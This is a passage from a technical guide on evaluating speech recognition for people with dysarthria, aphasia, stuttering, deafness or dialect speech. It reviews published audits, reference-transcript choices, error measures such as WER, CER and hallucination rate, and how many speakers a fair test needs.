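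The result for mild dysarthria is encouraging, but it comes from two speakers using good microphones. It may also depend on familiar text, because some of the sentences, such as "Usually minus several buttons", come from the Grandfather Passage. American speech clinicians have used this passage for decades, and it was probably in the models' training data. The study also doesn't show how the services handle commands such as "lights off", because it left out short phrases.

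#### Output in the wrong language

GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini sometimes transcribed severely impaired English speech as fluent text in another language. GPT-4o did this on 38 of 284 sentences and GPT-4o Mini on 54. For "Usually minus several buttons", GPT-4o produced text that looks like Welsh.

Alsayegh and Masood added written instructions to transcribe the English speech word for word. This cut the number of foreign-language transcripts to 11 or fewer for each model. GPT-4o's WER for severe dysarthria fell from 60% to between 53% and 55%, depending on the wording, and GPT-4o Mini's fell from 66% to about 55%. The instructions didn't improve how Google's Gemini models transcribed severe dysarthria, and the longest one raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's WER for moderate dysarthria from 22.5% to 27.1%.

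The settings named in a claim should therefore include the exact instruction and the language, and both should match what customers will have.

### The 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge

The Challenge was a competition to build better recognisers for impaired speech. The organisers used about 415 hours of recordings from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke. They gave teams the recordings of 424 speakers for training and development, and kept two test sets of 50 speakers each on a private server. Twenty-two teams submitted valid entries.

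The baseline, Whisper large-v2 without extra training, had a WER of 17.82% on the final test set. It was the best of the eight open models the organisers tried. The newer Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 22.81%. Twelve teams beat the baseline, and the winner reached 8.11% by training NVIDIA's Parakeet recogniser further on the Challenge recordings. These WERs are slightly low because the scorer compared each output with two versions of the reference and kept the lower WER.

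The 8.11% figure mostly reflects results for people with Parkinson's disease, who supplied 75.9% of the test speech. The project was recruiting only people with Parkinson's when it made most of the recordings, and the organisers then picked test speakers at random, regardless of diagnosis. The final test set had too few speakers with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or stroke to report separate results for them, so the score doesn't show how well speech recognition works for any of those three groups.

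For Parkinson's disease and ALS, Zheng and colleagues worked out a WER for each speaker. They report the mean and the between-speaker standard deviation, which measures how widely WER varies from one speaker to another:

| | Parkinson's disease | ALS |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: mean WER | 18.5% | 16.3% |
| Baseline: standard deviation | 19.3 points | 10.3 points |
| Winner: mean WER | 9.6% | 5.1% |
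| Winner: standard deviation | 14.0 points | 3.3 points |

For Parkinson's disease, the standard deviation of WER is larger than the mean. Since WER can't be negative, this implies that most speakers had a low WER and a few had a very high one. For example, nine people at 5% and one at 51% would have a mean of 9.6% and a standard deviation of about 14 points, close to the winner's figures. The winning system roughly halved the mean for Parkinson's disease but apparently still failed some people. Its results for ALS were much more even, though they come from few speakers.

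The two test sets also show how much a result can depend on who is in the sample. The organisers drew both sets from the same pool, but the baseline's WER was 15.0% on the first and 17.8% on the second. Whisper large-v3 did better than its faster "turbo" version on the first set and slightly worse on the second.

The project's data now has a better mix of conditions. Muller and colleagues count 420 speakers with Parkinson's disease, 311 with ALS, 240 with cerebral palsy, 165 with Down syndrome and 97 who have had a stroke. A tester could now draw a fixed number from each group instead of sampling at random. Muller and colleagues also report a WER of 14.0% for their own English model on a test set from a second Challenge. The model and test speakers were different from those in the earlier 8.11% result, so the higher WER doesn't mean the technology has got worse.

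### An audit of six services on aphasia

Aphasia affects language itself, so speakers with aphasia need to be grouped differently from speakers with dysarthria. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited six commercial services on interviews from AphasiaBank, a research archive, in which people retold stories and described pictures. The team cut the interviews into 4,342 recordings of 321 people with aphasia and 1,843 recordings of 216 people without it. They made the transcripts in October 2023, so the scores describe the services as they were then, but the methods and the problems they uncovered are still relevant.

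Pooled WER was between 12% and 17% for people with aphasia, depending on the service, and between 6% and 9% for the comparison group. Dividing the speakers by type of aphasia showed a much wider range:

| Group | Typical speech | Speakers | WER, average of six services |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aphasia | | 216 | 7% |
| Anomic | Fluent, with trouble finding words | 98 | 11.7% |
| Conduction | Fluent, with trouble repeating phrases | 32 | 15.9% |
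| Wernicke's | Fluent, with wrong words and poor understanding | 19 | 17.8% |
| Broca's | Short phrases that take effort | 89 | 21.5% |
| Global | Very little speech or understanding | 12 | 30.5% |

An overall error rate of about 15% for aphasia is too high for people with anomic aphasia and half the true rate for people with global aphasia. The best service also depended on the type of aphasia. Whisper ranked third of the six services for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia, although the global aphasia result comes from only 12 people.

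#### What changed when the team matched the groups

Mei and colleagues also compared 1,224 recordings from each group that were similar in the speaker's age, gender, ethnicity and education, and in background noise and number of words. They describe the results as consistent with the full comparison, because every service still had a higher WER for people with aphasia. But the gap shrank from 6–9 points to 1–5 points.

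The likely reason is the matching on word count. People with aphasia said 27 words per recording on average and the comparison group said 100, so matching favours the people with aphasia who talk most. Among the five types in the table, anomic aphasia, the mildest, accounted for 42% of recordings in the full data and 52% in the matched data. Saying little is part of the disorder, so matching on word count removes some of the difference that the audit was meant to measure.

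#### A ranking that reversed

Mei and colleagues scored the transcripts after several levels of normalisation. The lightest kept everything the person said, including fillers such as "um". The heaviest removed fillers, word fragments and repeated words and phrases. The table gives the average WER per recording for people with aphasia:

| Service | Everything kept | Fillers removed | Heaviest cleaning |
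|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chirp | 32% | 23% | 21% |
| OpenAI Whisper | 57% | 26% | 23% |
| Amazon | 58% | 25% | 24% |
| AssemblyAI | 61% | 30% | 24% |
| Microsoft Azure | 64% | 28% | 26% |
| Rev AI | 78% | 20% | 19% |

Rev AI went from last place to first once the scorer removed fillers. Most of the services leave fillers out, so scoring them against a reference transcript that keeps fillers counts every omitted "um" as an error. Each scoring rule is defensible, so a company could choose whichever one ranked its product first. But all six people with aphasia who answered a question about transcripts preferred the heaviest cleaning.

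Mei and colleagues emphasise a smaller reversal, saying that Whisper beat Amazon with the lightest cleaning and Amazon beat Whisper with the heaviest. Their published averages differ slightly, with Whisper ahead with both the lightest and the heaviest cleaning, and Amazon one point ahead when only fillers were removed. The order did change with the cleaning rule, but the two services were always too close for either to be a clear winner.

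#### Invented text

The team also checked by hand for hallucinations in 1,198 recordings with unusually bad scores. They found 56, all from Whisper, and 53 of these were in recordings of people with aphasia. That is about 1.2% of the aphasia recordings, against 0.2% for the comparison group, and the true rates may be higher because the team did not check the rest. In 35 cases Whisper produced text in another language, and in 16 it produced unrelated material such as video captions or website text.

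Long pauses seem to partly explain why hallucinations were more common for people with aphasia. On average, silence and background noise made up 30% of their recordings and 18% of the comparison group's, and transcripts of recordings with more silence were more likely to contain hallucinations. Even after allowing for silence, noise and demographic differences, the odds of a hallucination were about 4.5 times as high for people with aphasia.

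In a follow-up experiment in February 2024, the researchers altered 241 recordings in seven ways, for example by adding silence or noise, and transcribed both the altered and original versions. Whisper hallucinated in 85 transcripts of people with aphasia and 65 of the comparison group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Poor audio can therefore cause hallucinations in transcripts of anyone's speech, but in ordinary recordings they were much more common for people with aphasia.

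The audit probably understates the errors for people with aphasia. It excluded every recording that contained an unintelligible word or had three words or fewer, and both rules remove more speech from the people with the most severe aphasia.

### Stuttering and deaf speech

A test should cover each form of stuttering, because repeated sounds can add words to the transcript, drawn-out sounds can change a word, and the software can treat a silent block as the end of speech. Severity varies from day to day and between situations, so recordings of someone reading alone may not represent how the same person speaks on the phone to a bank.

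*STEAMROLLER* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested open recognisers on FluencyBank, an archive of English speech by people who stutter. The WER was 21.5% for Whisper's small "base" model, 27.1% for data2vec and 35.9% for wav2vec2. On a Mandarin collection, SenseVoice had a WER of 41.9%. These are all small or older models, and the study had no comparison group of fluent speakers, so the figures can't be used to estimate the gap between fluent speakers and people who stutter in current products. The study also left out 128 of FluencyBank's 245 recordings, which were conversations between children and adults, so the English results are little evidence of how well the models recognise children's speech.

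Xu and colleagues then used several copies of GPT-4o to correct the transcripts, which lowered the WER to 15.4% for Whisper, 14.6% for data2vec, 23.1% for wav2vec2 and 21.7% for SenseVoice. In a separate study with 23 people who stutter, this correction cut WER by about 7–11% for moderate and severe stuttering and by 3% for mild stuttering. Such a correction step could therefore narrow a product's gap between severity levels. But it may change words that the recogniser got right, so a tester should score the transcripts before and after correction.

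More research on how well recognisers transcribe stuttered speech would help. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, reviewed 228 papers on speech technology and stuttering. Of these, 170 were at least partly about identifying or classifying stuttering, which is a different task from transcribing what the person said. English was the focus of 152 papers, and German, the next most common language, was the focus of 22. A company that sells a recogniser in other languages is unlikely to find a published result for its customers who stutter.

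Deaf speakers also need their own strata. Their speech muscles usually work normally, so scales for dysarthria don't fit them, and Muller and colleagues left 29 speakers with hearing impairment out of their dysarthria count for this reason. People who were deaf before they learned to speak had to learn sounds they couldn't hear, and their speech often differs much more from hearing people's speech than the speech of someone who lost their hearing at 60 does. A tester should therefore record when the hearing loss began, whether the person mainly speaks or signs, and how well unfamiliar listeners understand them. The aphasia audit's design, with a comparison group and results for each subgroup, also suits deaf speech, and Mei and colleagues took part of their method from a 2024 study of deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers.

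### Systems that cut in during pauses

Many systems treat a long enough silence as the end of speech, which is a problem for people who pause to find a word, get stuck on a sound or need to take a breath. Microsoft's default service had a WER of 79% in the aphasia audit because it stopped transcribing at long pauses. Mei and colleagues switched to a version that keeps listening, which brought the WER into line with the other services. Google's default model often returned nothing and had a WER of 57% until they replaced it.

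Replacing these models was reasonable for comparing how well the companies' software recognises words. But a customer using the default would have had the 79% version, so a test also needs a separate check for cut-offs.

A tester can detect cut-off recordings by comparing the time of the last transcribed word, which many services provide, with the time when the person stopped speaking. If the transcript ends more than, say, two seconds early, the recording counts as cut off. The report can then give the share of cut-off recordings in each stratum along with the WER. The developer can fix cut-offs by making the system wait longer before it stops listening, which may be much easier than improving recognition.

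The check only works if the recordings still contain their pauses. Testers often trim silences or cut recordings into short pieces before running the software, which would hide the problem. They should also score an empty transcript as a failure instead of dropping it. In the aphasia audit, services returned nothing for between 9 and 113 recordings, more of them from people with aphasia, and Mei and colleagues gave each one a WER of 100%.

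### Keeping test sentences out of the training data

Projects that collect impaired speech often ask many people to read the same sentences. In the Challenge's final test set, 55% of the recordings had text that also appeared in the training data. Zheng and colleagues left these recordings out of the scoring, so the 8.11% result covers only text that was not in the training data.

Testing with repeated sentences can hide errors on impaired speech, as it can with unfamiliar accents, because the recogniser relies more on which words are likely when the sound is unclear. The same speaker's results could be much worse on new sentences.

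The test speakers also have to be different from the training speakers, so Muller and colleagues check automatically that nobody appears in both sets. An earlier version of this check found dozens of speakers who did. Speaker codes such as "S01" can refer to different people in different collections, so a tester who combines collections should rename the codes first. For Italian, 341 of the 344 real recordings available to Muller and colleagues for testing had been in the training data, so they didn't report a result.

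Artificial speech isn't a safe substitute for new recordings. Muller and colleagues tested a Mandarin recogniser on speech from software that had also produced some of the recogniser's training data. The character error rate, which is like WER but counts written characters, was 4.7%, compared with 33.7% on real speech from people with dysarthria. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from seven people, one of whom supplied nearly three-quarters of the recordings. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 60%, but even the bottom of that range is more than three times the error rate on artificial speech.

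TORGO has been public since 2012, so any of the eight commercial services in that study may have been trained on it. New recordings of unpublished text are again the safer choice, and the speakers should be people who haven't contributed to public collections.

### Consent, privacy and people who can't take part

Aphasia can make a consent form hard to understand, even for someone who is able to decide whether to take part. Mei and colleagues trained in Supported Conversation for Adults with Aphasia, a method for communicating with people with aphasia and getting meaningful consent from them. Testers recording people with aphasia should budget for this kind of training or work with a therapist.

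The consent form also has to cover what the tester will do with the recordings. Muller and colleagues describe a Ghanaian collection whose form allows the recordings to be used only for training a speech recogniser, so testing one with them would need new permission. They also note that ethics approval for one study doesn't automatically cover reuse of its recordings in another. A form for a recognition test should state whether the audio will be sent to outside companies or kept for testing later versions, and how speakers can withdraw.

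Alsayegh and Masood warn that companies may store recordings sent to their cloud services or use them to improve their models, and that the companies' policies can change. Mei and colleagues opted out of this with all six services before they started. The Challenge avoided the problem by having teams submit their systems to a private server, so the test recordings never left it.

Speakers in small groups can be identifiable. Muller and colleagues cite research that found people with dysarthria no easier to identify by voice than healthy speakers. The larger risk comes from the speaker's description. Someone with access to a hospital's patient list may be able to identify the only participant in a collection from just the country, condition, hospital and date. Muller and colleagues therefore publish only the language and the broad cause of impairment for collections with one speaker. A tester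 who reports results for each person can similarly give the type and severity but leave out exact age, place and recording date.

Results for severe impairment usually come from people who were well enough to take part. The Challenge's speakers joined through patient organisations and recorded themselves at home on their own devices, sometimes for hours. People who tire quickly, can't operate a phone or have no one to help them are less likely to volunteer. In TORGO, speaker F01 made 117 recordings, while the other seven speakers made between 371 and 546 each. Only 20 of hers were long enough or otherwise suitable for the study, so she has little effect on averages over sentences.

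Testers can reduce this bias with short sessions, home visits and a helper who runs the recording equipment. They can also accept a few sentences instead of requiring a full set. Testers should report how many people they approached, how many couldn't finish and how many recordings they discarded as unintelligible. If a relative or regular carer can understand a discarded recording, they can help write its reference transcript so that the tester can score it.

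Some people can't take part because they can no longer speak. Bernard Muller, the first author of *CANDOR*, has motor neurone disease and communicates with an eye-gaze system. Alsayegh and Masood recommend that products for people with severe dysarthria combine voice with other input, such as touch, switches or eye gaze. A company that claims its voice product works for "people with ALS" should say which stage of the disease it tested and what the product offers people whose speech gets worse.

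## Choosing reference transcripts and error measures

Before scoring the recordings, the tester has to decide what counts as an error. That decision can create a gap between two groups of speakers or hide one. Suppose a person who stutters says "call my my my sister um tonight". A verbatim transcript keeps all seven words, and an intended transcript keeps only the four the speaker meant, "call my sister tonight". The table scores three possible outputs against both:

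| Output | WER against verbatim | WER against intended |
|---|---|---|
| call my sister tonight | 43% | 0% |
| call my my my sister um tonight | 0% | 75% |
| call my my sister tonight | 29% | 25% |

Now suppose a fluent speaker says "call my sister tonight" and every system gets it right. The systems in the first two rows misrecognized no words, but the gap between the two speakers still depends on the references. For a system that tidies speech, like the first row, the gap is 43 points with verbatim references and zero with intended ones. For a system that writes down every repetition, like the second row, it is zero with verbatim references and 75 points with intended ones.

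The right reference transcript depends on what the text is for. Someone who stutters wants the intended version when dictating an email, while a speech therapist studying the stutter wants the verbatim one. Intended transcripts take more judgement to write, especially for aphasia. If someone says "fork" and means "spoon", software that writes "fork" has recognised the word correctly, so the intended transcript should keep "fork" and drop only the repetitions and fillers.

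### Eleven models and two references

Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, ran 11 open models on 3,430 clips from FluencyBank interviews with people who stutter, using a version of the collection that has both kinds of transcript. They used each model's default settings and removed only differences in capitals and punctuation. These are the results for the five models that did best against the intended transcripts:

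| Model | WER, intended | Rank | WER, verbatim | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | 13.9% | 1 | 22.0% | 2 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 16.1% | 2 | 25.0% | 3 |
| NVIDIA Transducer | 23.8% | 3 | 28.3% | 6 |
| NVIDIA FastConformer | 25.6% | 4 | 25.5% | 4 |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.4% | 5 | 17.2% | 1 |

NVIDIA's CTC model ranked first for verbatim transcription and fifth for intended transcription. Toyin and colleagues attribute this difference to how the models produce text. Canary and Whisper predict each word partly from the words they have already output, so they tend to leave out repetitions, while CTC models rely more directly on the sound at each moment and tend to keep the repetitions.

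The pattern is less clear among the weaker models. SpeechBrain's Transformer also predicts from earlier words, but its WER was lower against the verbatim transcripts (62%) than against the intended ones (73%). One likely reason is that verbatim transcripts contain more words, so the same number of errors gives a lower WER. The benchmark shows that the choice of reference can change a ranking, but it has no fluent speakers, so it can't measure a gap between groups.

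Some errors went beyond differences of style. Canary transcribed "I had the th the th th therapy" as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." With both references, the best models had the most trouble with repeated parts or groups of syllables and the least with drawn-out sounds. A system would therefore look better on a test whose speakers mostly draw out sounds than on one whose speakers mostly repeat syllables or parts of them.

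### The Speech Accessibility Project Challenge's rule

The Challenge avoided choosing between the two references. Its scorer compared each output with both and kept the lower WER, with a limit of 100% for each utterance:

utterance WER = the lowest of: WER against verbatim, WER against intended, 100%

The overall figure is the average of these rates, weighted by the word count of the reference the scorer used. Zheng and colleagues chose the two references because some products need every repetition transcribed and others need only the message.

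Under this rule, both the tidy and the word-for-word outputs in the "call my sister" example score 0%. This is fair to developers who chose different styles, but it also lets a system switch styles between sentences without losing points, which would annoy people using it for dictation. Fluent speech has only one reference, so keeping the lower score can only help speakers with disfluencies and will tend to narrow the gap between them and fluent speakers. The rule affects only sentences where the references differ. On the Challenge's final test set, 11.9% of the Whisper baseline's outputs scored better against the intended reference, 3.5% scored better against the verbatim one, and the rest scored the same against both.

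The cap can also hide large differences between systems. Suppose two systems each transcribe ten four-word sentences and get nine right. On the tenth, system A writes nothing and system B writes 40 words of repeated nonsense. Without a cap, A's pooled WER is 10% and B's is 100%. With the cap, both are 10%, although missing text and a paragraph of invented text cause very different problems for a user.

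Such runaway outputs can make up a large share of all errors. Hamed's *What Is in a WER?* (2026) tested Whisper on Sudanese Arabic and counted the clips whose output was more than three times as long as the reference. On one test set, about 1.4% of clips had outputs this long from Whisper large-v3, and they accounted for 14% of the word errors. An output that long has a WER above 200%, so capping it at 100% would remove more than half of its errors. *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a study of speech recognition in noise, reports that Whisper's loops pushed word accuracy (100% minus WER) as low as −2,061%.

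The cap makes results more stable. In the example, system B's uncapped WER of 100% makes it look as if the system gets nothing right, but nine of its ten transcripts are perfect. A good solution is to report, for each stratum, WER with and without the cap and the share of utterances that reach it. This matters most when one group triggers more runaway text, as people with aphasia did in the audit of six services.

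The second Challenge, in 2026, kept the cap and the two references, and *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* uses the same rule. Comparing these figures with an ordinary WER from another study would make that study's system look worse than it is.

### Dialect, spelling and normalisation

A reference transcript in standard grammar gives better scores to software that rewrites what people say. For example, a speaker of African American English may say "they almost alike", without "are". If the software writes "they are almost alike", it has added one word to three, and the WER is 33%. But if the transcriber also added "are" to the reference, the same output scores 0%, and software that kept the speaker's words scores 25%.

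Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, measured how leaving out "is" or "are" affected five open recognisers, using 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. The missing verb affected an utterance's WER more than dropping the last consonant of a word, as in "tes'" for "test", which mainly affected that word. Larger or better-trained versions of the same recogniser made fewer errors overall, but didn't consistently reduce the effect of either feature. They tested older recognisers and the smallest English version of Whisper, so the effects may differ in current products.

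The recordings come from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, whose transcribers keep dialect grammar but use standard spelling regardless of pronunciation. They would write "they almost alike", but "test" even if the speaker said "tes'". This rule is sensible for most tests because software should keep a speaker's words but doesn't need to spell out an accent.

Even professional transcribers disagree about such speech. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compares four human transcripts of the same ten hours from that corpus. Scoring one transcript against another gave WERs between 10% and 20%, and a recogniser's WER could change by five points depending on which transcript was the reference. The largest identified source of disagreement was how verbatim the transcripts were, followed by dialect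 grammar. Part of a measured gap between groups could therefore come from the transcribers. Testers should hire transcribers who know the variety, give them the same written instructions for every group, and have two of them transcribe a sample independently.

Spelling can cause similar problems in languages without a settled standard. Hamed trained a version of Whisper on Sudanese television speech and tested it on two collections, where its WERs were 71.5% and 43.0%. The collections' transcribers had different habits, such as whether to attach the word for "and" to the next word. After Hamed normalised the Arabic spelling, the WERs were 58.8% and 43.5%, so spelling accounted for nearly half the original gap. Before normalisation, the model's WER on the first collection was 5.2 points higher than that of Whisper large-v3 without this training. Afterwards it was 0.4 points lower, though neither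 difference was statistically significant.

Whisper's general-purpose normaliser reduced these errors by at most one point, so a tester can't assume that a standard tool covers a particular dialect. Rules written for one collection can also worsen scores on another. Attaching "and" to the next word slightly raised the trained models' WER on the second collection, where the models' output and the reference transcripts already followed the same convention.

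Numbers can distort WER in any language. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) points out that WERs are inconsistent because some systems write numbers as digits and others as words. If the reference is "twenty percent environmental", the output "20 percent environmental" has a WER of 33%. If one group's script has more prices or dates than another's, number formatting alone can produce a gap between their WERs. Converting all numbers to words solves this problem, but *Preference-ASR* (2026) notes that it can penalise a system that correctly wrote "22nd" when the user asked for digits. The paper's normaliser turns off rules that conflict with the user's request.

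A large language model can also judge the transcript. *LASER* (2025) gives the model a list of differences to ignore, including alternative spellings, joined or separated compound words and regional forms. This is useful for languages with many accepted spellings. But if regional and standard forms count as equal, the evaluation won't detect software that replaces one with the other.

No single set of rules suits every purpose, so testers should score each transcript under at least two and publish all the scores. A strict set might ignore only capitals and punctuation. A lenient one might also accept different spellings, number formats and contractions, and remove fillers. If a gap between groups nearly disappears under the lenient rules, it came mostly from differences in transcription conventions. No set should add or delete words to standardise grammar. Testers should also choose the rules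 before seeing any results, because removing fillers moved one service from last place to first in the aphasia audit.

### Character error rate

Character error rate (CER) penalizes a nearly correct word less than a completely wrong one, which is important in languages that pack several grammatical parts into one word. *WAXAL* (2026), which describes a collection of African-language speech, argues for reporting both CER and word error rate (WER), because WER counts a long word as entirely wrong if one prefix or suffix is wrong.

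CER is also becoming more common for impaired speech. The Speech Accessibility Project made it the main measure of the second Challenge, arguing that it agrees better with human judgements and is more sensitive to pronunciation differences in dysarthria. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, give both scores for their entries on the first hidden test set. The official baseline had a CER of 15.3% and a WER of 21.5%, and their best entry had 7.8% and 11.7%. Training on impaired speech cut CER by 49% and WER by 46%. Both measures ranked their entries in the same order.

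Mistakes can be serious even when the character error rate (CER) is low. If someone says "I can't come" and the software writes "I can come", only two of the 12 characters are missing, but the meaning is reversed.

### Meaning-based scores

Some newer measures estimate how much of the meaning a transcript keeps. Most use a language model to turn the reference and the output into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compare the lists. BERTScore does this word by word, while SemDist compares whole sentences. *Evaluating User Perception of Speech Recognition System Quality with Semantic Distance Metric* (2021), which evaluates SemDist, gives the example of "I smell hot dogs" transcribed as "I smell hotdogs", which has a WER of 50% but a SemDist of zero.

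The first Challenge used SemScore, a weighted combination of three measures: whether the output logically follows from the reference (0.40), how alike the two sound (0.32) and BERTScore (0.28). Zheng and colleagues based the weights on ratings from six people, who judged how well they could understand the speaker's meaning from each transcript.

The Challenge produced a clear case of the two measures disagreeing. The speaker said "how do you spell exercise":

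| Output | WER | SemScore |
|---|---|---|
| how do you feel exercise | 20% | 41.8% |
| how to spell exercise | 40% | 90.4% |

The second output has twice as many word errors, but a reader can still tell what the person wanted.

Meaning-based scores can be wrong too, especially on short phrases. When Toyin and colleagues compared three measures on the phrase "you're a bully", BERTScore, where 1 is a perfect match, gave the output "your your bullet" 0.84. It gave "calgary center" and "cali or centers" the same score, 0.86, as transcripts of the name "callier center", though their WERs were about 30% and 100%. SeMaScore, a measure designed for speech recognition, gave the harmless output "20 percent environmental" only 0.63, about the same as the 0.61 it gave "you're bullied" for "you're a bully". Meaning-based scores should therefore be reported alongside WER, not in place of it.

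#### Does WER miss the burden on atypical speakers?

Cheng and colleagues argue that WER hides a "diversity tax", the extra work that recognition errors create for people with marginalised or atypical speech. They ran four recognisers on five speech collections and calculated six measures for about 185,000 samples. They then used a statistical model to predict each measure from the speaker's age, sex, first language and speech impairment, the recording's noise and length, and the recogniser and collection. The model explained 4% of the variation in WER and 1% in CER, but 29% in EmbER, a version of WER with a smaller penalty for substitutions that are close in meaning. They conclude that WER is less sensitive than EmbER to who is speaking.

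The 29% doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it includes differences between recognisers and collections as well as between speakers. Match error rate and word information lost were also more sensitive than WER, although they only count words and ignore meaning. Neither can exceed 100%, but WER has no upper limit, so a few looping transcripts can add a lot of variation that no fact about the speaker would predict. This probably explains part of WER's weakness here. The EmbER results also put second-language speakers among the easier cases, which conflicts with most accent tests and may reflect which recordings the collections contain.

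Results from the first Challenge suggest that meaning-based scores mostly track WER. Across 29 top systems, the correlation between WER and SemScore was −0.96, and the rankings usually differed only where systems had very similar scores. The Speech Accessibility Project (2025) reported that the winning team, which came first on both measures, had concentrated on WER because it knew the two were closely related.

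But measures that rank systems similarly can still show different gaps between groups of speakers. The Whisper baseline had almost the same WER for Parkinson's disease (17.1%) and ALS (16.9%), but its transcripts kept less of the meaning for speakers with ALS, with a SemScore of 74.1% compared with 78.0% for Parkinson's. The ALS group was small, so the difference may not hold for other speakers. The two measures didn't always match across systems either. On the final test set, Whisper large-v2 had a WER five points lower than large-v3, but both had a SemScore of about 76%.

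A study of captions gives another reason for caution about replacing WER. Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, asked 216 caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, to rate clips from live television. They tested several measures, including ACE2, which weights each error by the importance of the word and the change in meaning. For ASR captions without delay, the strength of the correlation with viewers' ratings was 0.39 for WER, 0.29 for ACE2 and 0.38 for NER, a score in which trained evaluators grade each error. For broadcasters' own captions, the correlations were between 0.63 and 0.69. ASR captions varied less in quality, which tends to weaken a correlation, but ACE2 still did no better than WER.

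The same study found that timing affects viewers' ratings of captions as much as accuracy does, but measures of the text alone can't detect delays. On a 7-point scale, viewers rated ASR captions 5.2 when they were in sync and 4.8 with a two-second delay. They rated the broadcasters' captions 5.1 in sync and 3.7 with their original delay, which averaged about eight seconds.

WER is therefore a reasonable main measure for comparing groups, provided the tester handles runaway outputs and transcription conventions separately. A meaning-based score is worth adding when two groups have similar WERs, because one group's errors may change the meaning more than the other's.

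### Hallucination rate

WER counts a hallucinated word the same as a misheard one. Readers can often guess the right word behind a mishearing, but a fluent invented phrase gives them no clue that anything is wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of recordings whose transcript contains invented text.

In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check the output of seven recognisers on 3,611 clips from company earnings calls. The annotators worked from the audio because the supplied reference transcripts were often wrong, and they marked any text that didn't match the sound of the recording. Two people checked each clip, and a third settled disagreements.

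Depending on the recogniser, between 21% and 44% of transcripts contained a hallucination. These rates are much higher than a typical user would see, because the researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed. Many hallucinations were short, such as "thank you" or "okay", but a language model judged more than a quarter of each recogniser's hallucinations to be severe, meaning that they contradicted what was said or changed its sense. Some hallucinations appeared in transcripts with a WER of only 6.25%, or one error in 16 words.

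Software can't yet replace human checks for hallucinations. The best detector in the study found 59% of the Whisper transcripts that contained hallucinations, and 54% of the transcripts it flagged contained one. A practical method is to flag every output that is empty, in the wrong language or more than three times as long as the reference, and have people check all of these against the audio. They should also check a random sample of the remaining outputs from each stratum, because short, fluent hallucinations won't trigger any of the flags.

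### Critical words and values

For many uses, a few words matter more than the rest. Voice Code Bench tests this with 300 recordings of workplace English containing 1,482 values that have to be right, such as phone numbers, file paths and command options. Zhong and Bezzam (2026) announced its addition to the public ranking in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*. Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had a word error rate near 10%, but Whisper got 87.31% of the values right (about 188 errors) and Parakeet 78.81% (about 314 errors).

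A language model gives credit if a reader could recover the value from the transcript, whether it appears as "--dry-run" or is clearly spelled out in words. This is fair if another program will convert the words, but too generous if the transcript goes straight into a form. Testers should choose between this rule and a strict character-by-character match based on how the product uses the transcript.

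Testers can do the same for accents and impairments by listing the product's critical items in advance, having every speaker say the same number of them, and reporting the share that the system gets right in each stratum. For a pharmacy line, the list would include drug names and doses. It should also include words such as "not" and "no", because missing one can reverse an instruction while barely changing the WER.

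### Measures for each use

For every use, the report should give uncapped WER for each stratum under the strict and lenient rules, so that readers can compare it with other tests. The table adds the measures that matter most for four common uses:

| Use | Reference | Main measure | Also report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation | Intended, in the speaker's own grammar | Speaker-averaged WER | CER and the share of sentences that need no correction |
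| Captions | Every word said, scored with and without fillers | WER and delay in seconds | Hallucination rate and ratings from deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers |
| Medical notes | Intended, checked against the audio | Share of drug names, doses and negations that are right | Hallucination rate, from people listening to the recordings |
| Commands | Intended | Share of commands with every critical word right | Empty outputs and task success |

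For medical notes, testers should score the transcript and the finished note separately, because a program that summarises the consultation can make mistakes or leave out something the patient said even when the transcript is correct.

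## How many speakers each group needs

The precision of a group's result depends mainly on the number of speakers. When a system handles someone's accent badly, it will make errors in most of their recordings, so a fiftieth recording from the same person adds little information about other people with that accent. A test with thousands of recordings is therefore still small if only a few people made them.

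### Why more recordings stop helping

A group's average WER is uncertain because people in the group differ from each other, and because each person's utterances vary around that person's own average. For n speakers with m utterances each, the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the group's average is

variance = σb² / n + σw² / (n × m)

where σb is the between-speaker standard deviation and σw is the standard deviation of one person's utterances. Recording more utterances per person shrinks only the second term, while recruiting more people shrinks both. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, split the variance in the same way for psychology experiments. In one of their examples, extra trials stopped helping after about 50 per person.

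Suppose σb is 15 points and σw is 30 points. The table shows how many speakers each group needs for a test to detect a 10-point gap, using a formula that the next part derives:

| Utterances per speaker | Standard deviation of the speakers' measured WERs | Speakers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5 points | 177 |
| 10 | 17.7 points | 50 |
| 50 | 15.6 points | 39 |
| 200 | 15.1 points | 37 |
| Unlimited | 15.0 points | 36 |

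Using ten utterances per speaker instead of one cuts the number of speakers needed by more than two-thirds, but going from 50 to 200 utterances saves only two speakers per group.

#### The design effect

Another way to describe the problem is to work out how many independent utterances a set of recordings is worth. If ρ is the correlation between utterances of the same speaker, the tester divides the total by the design effect:

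design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

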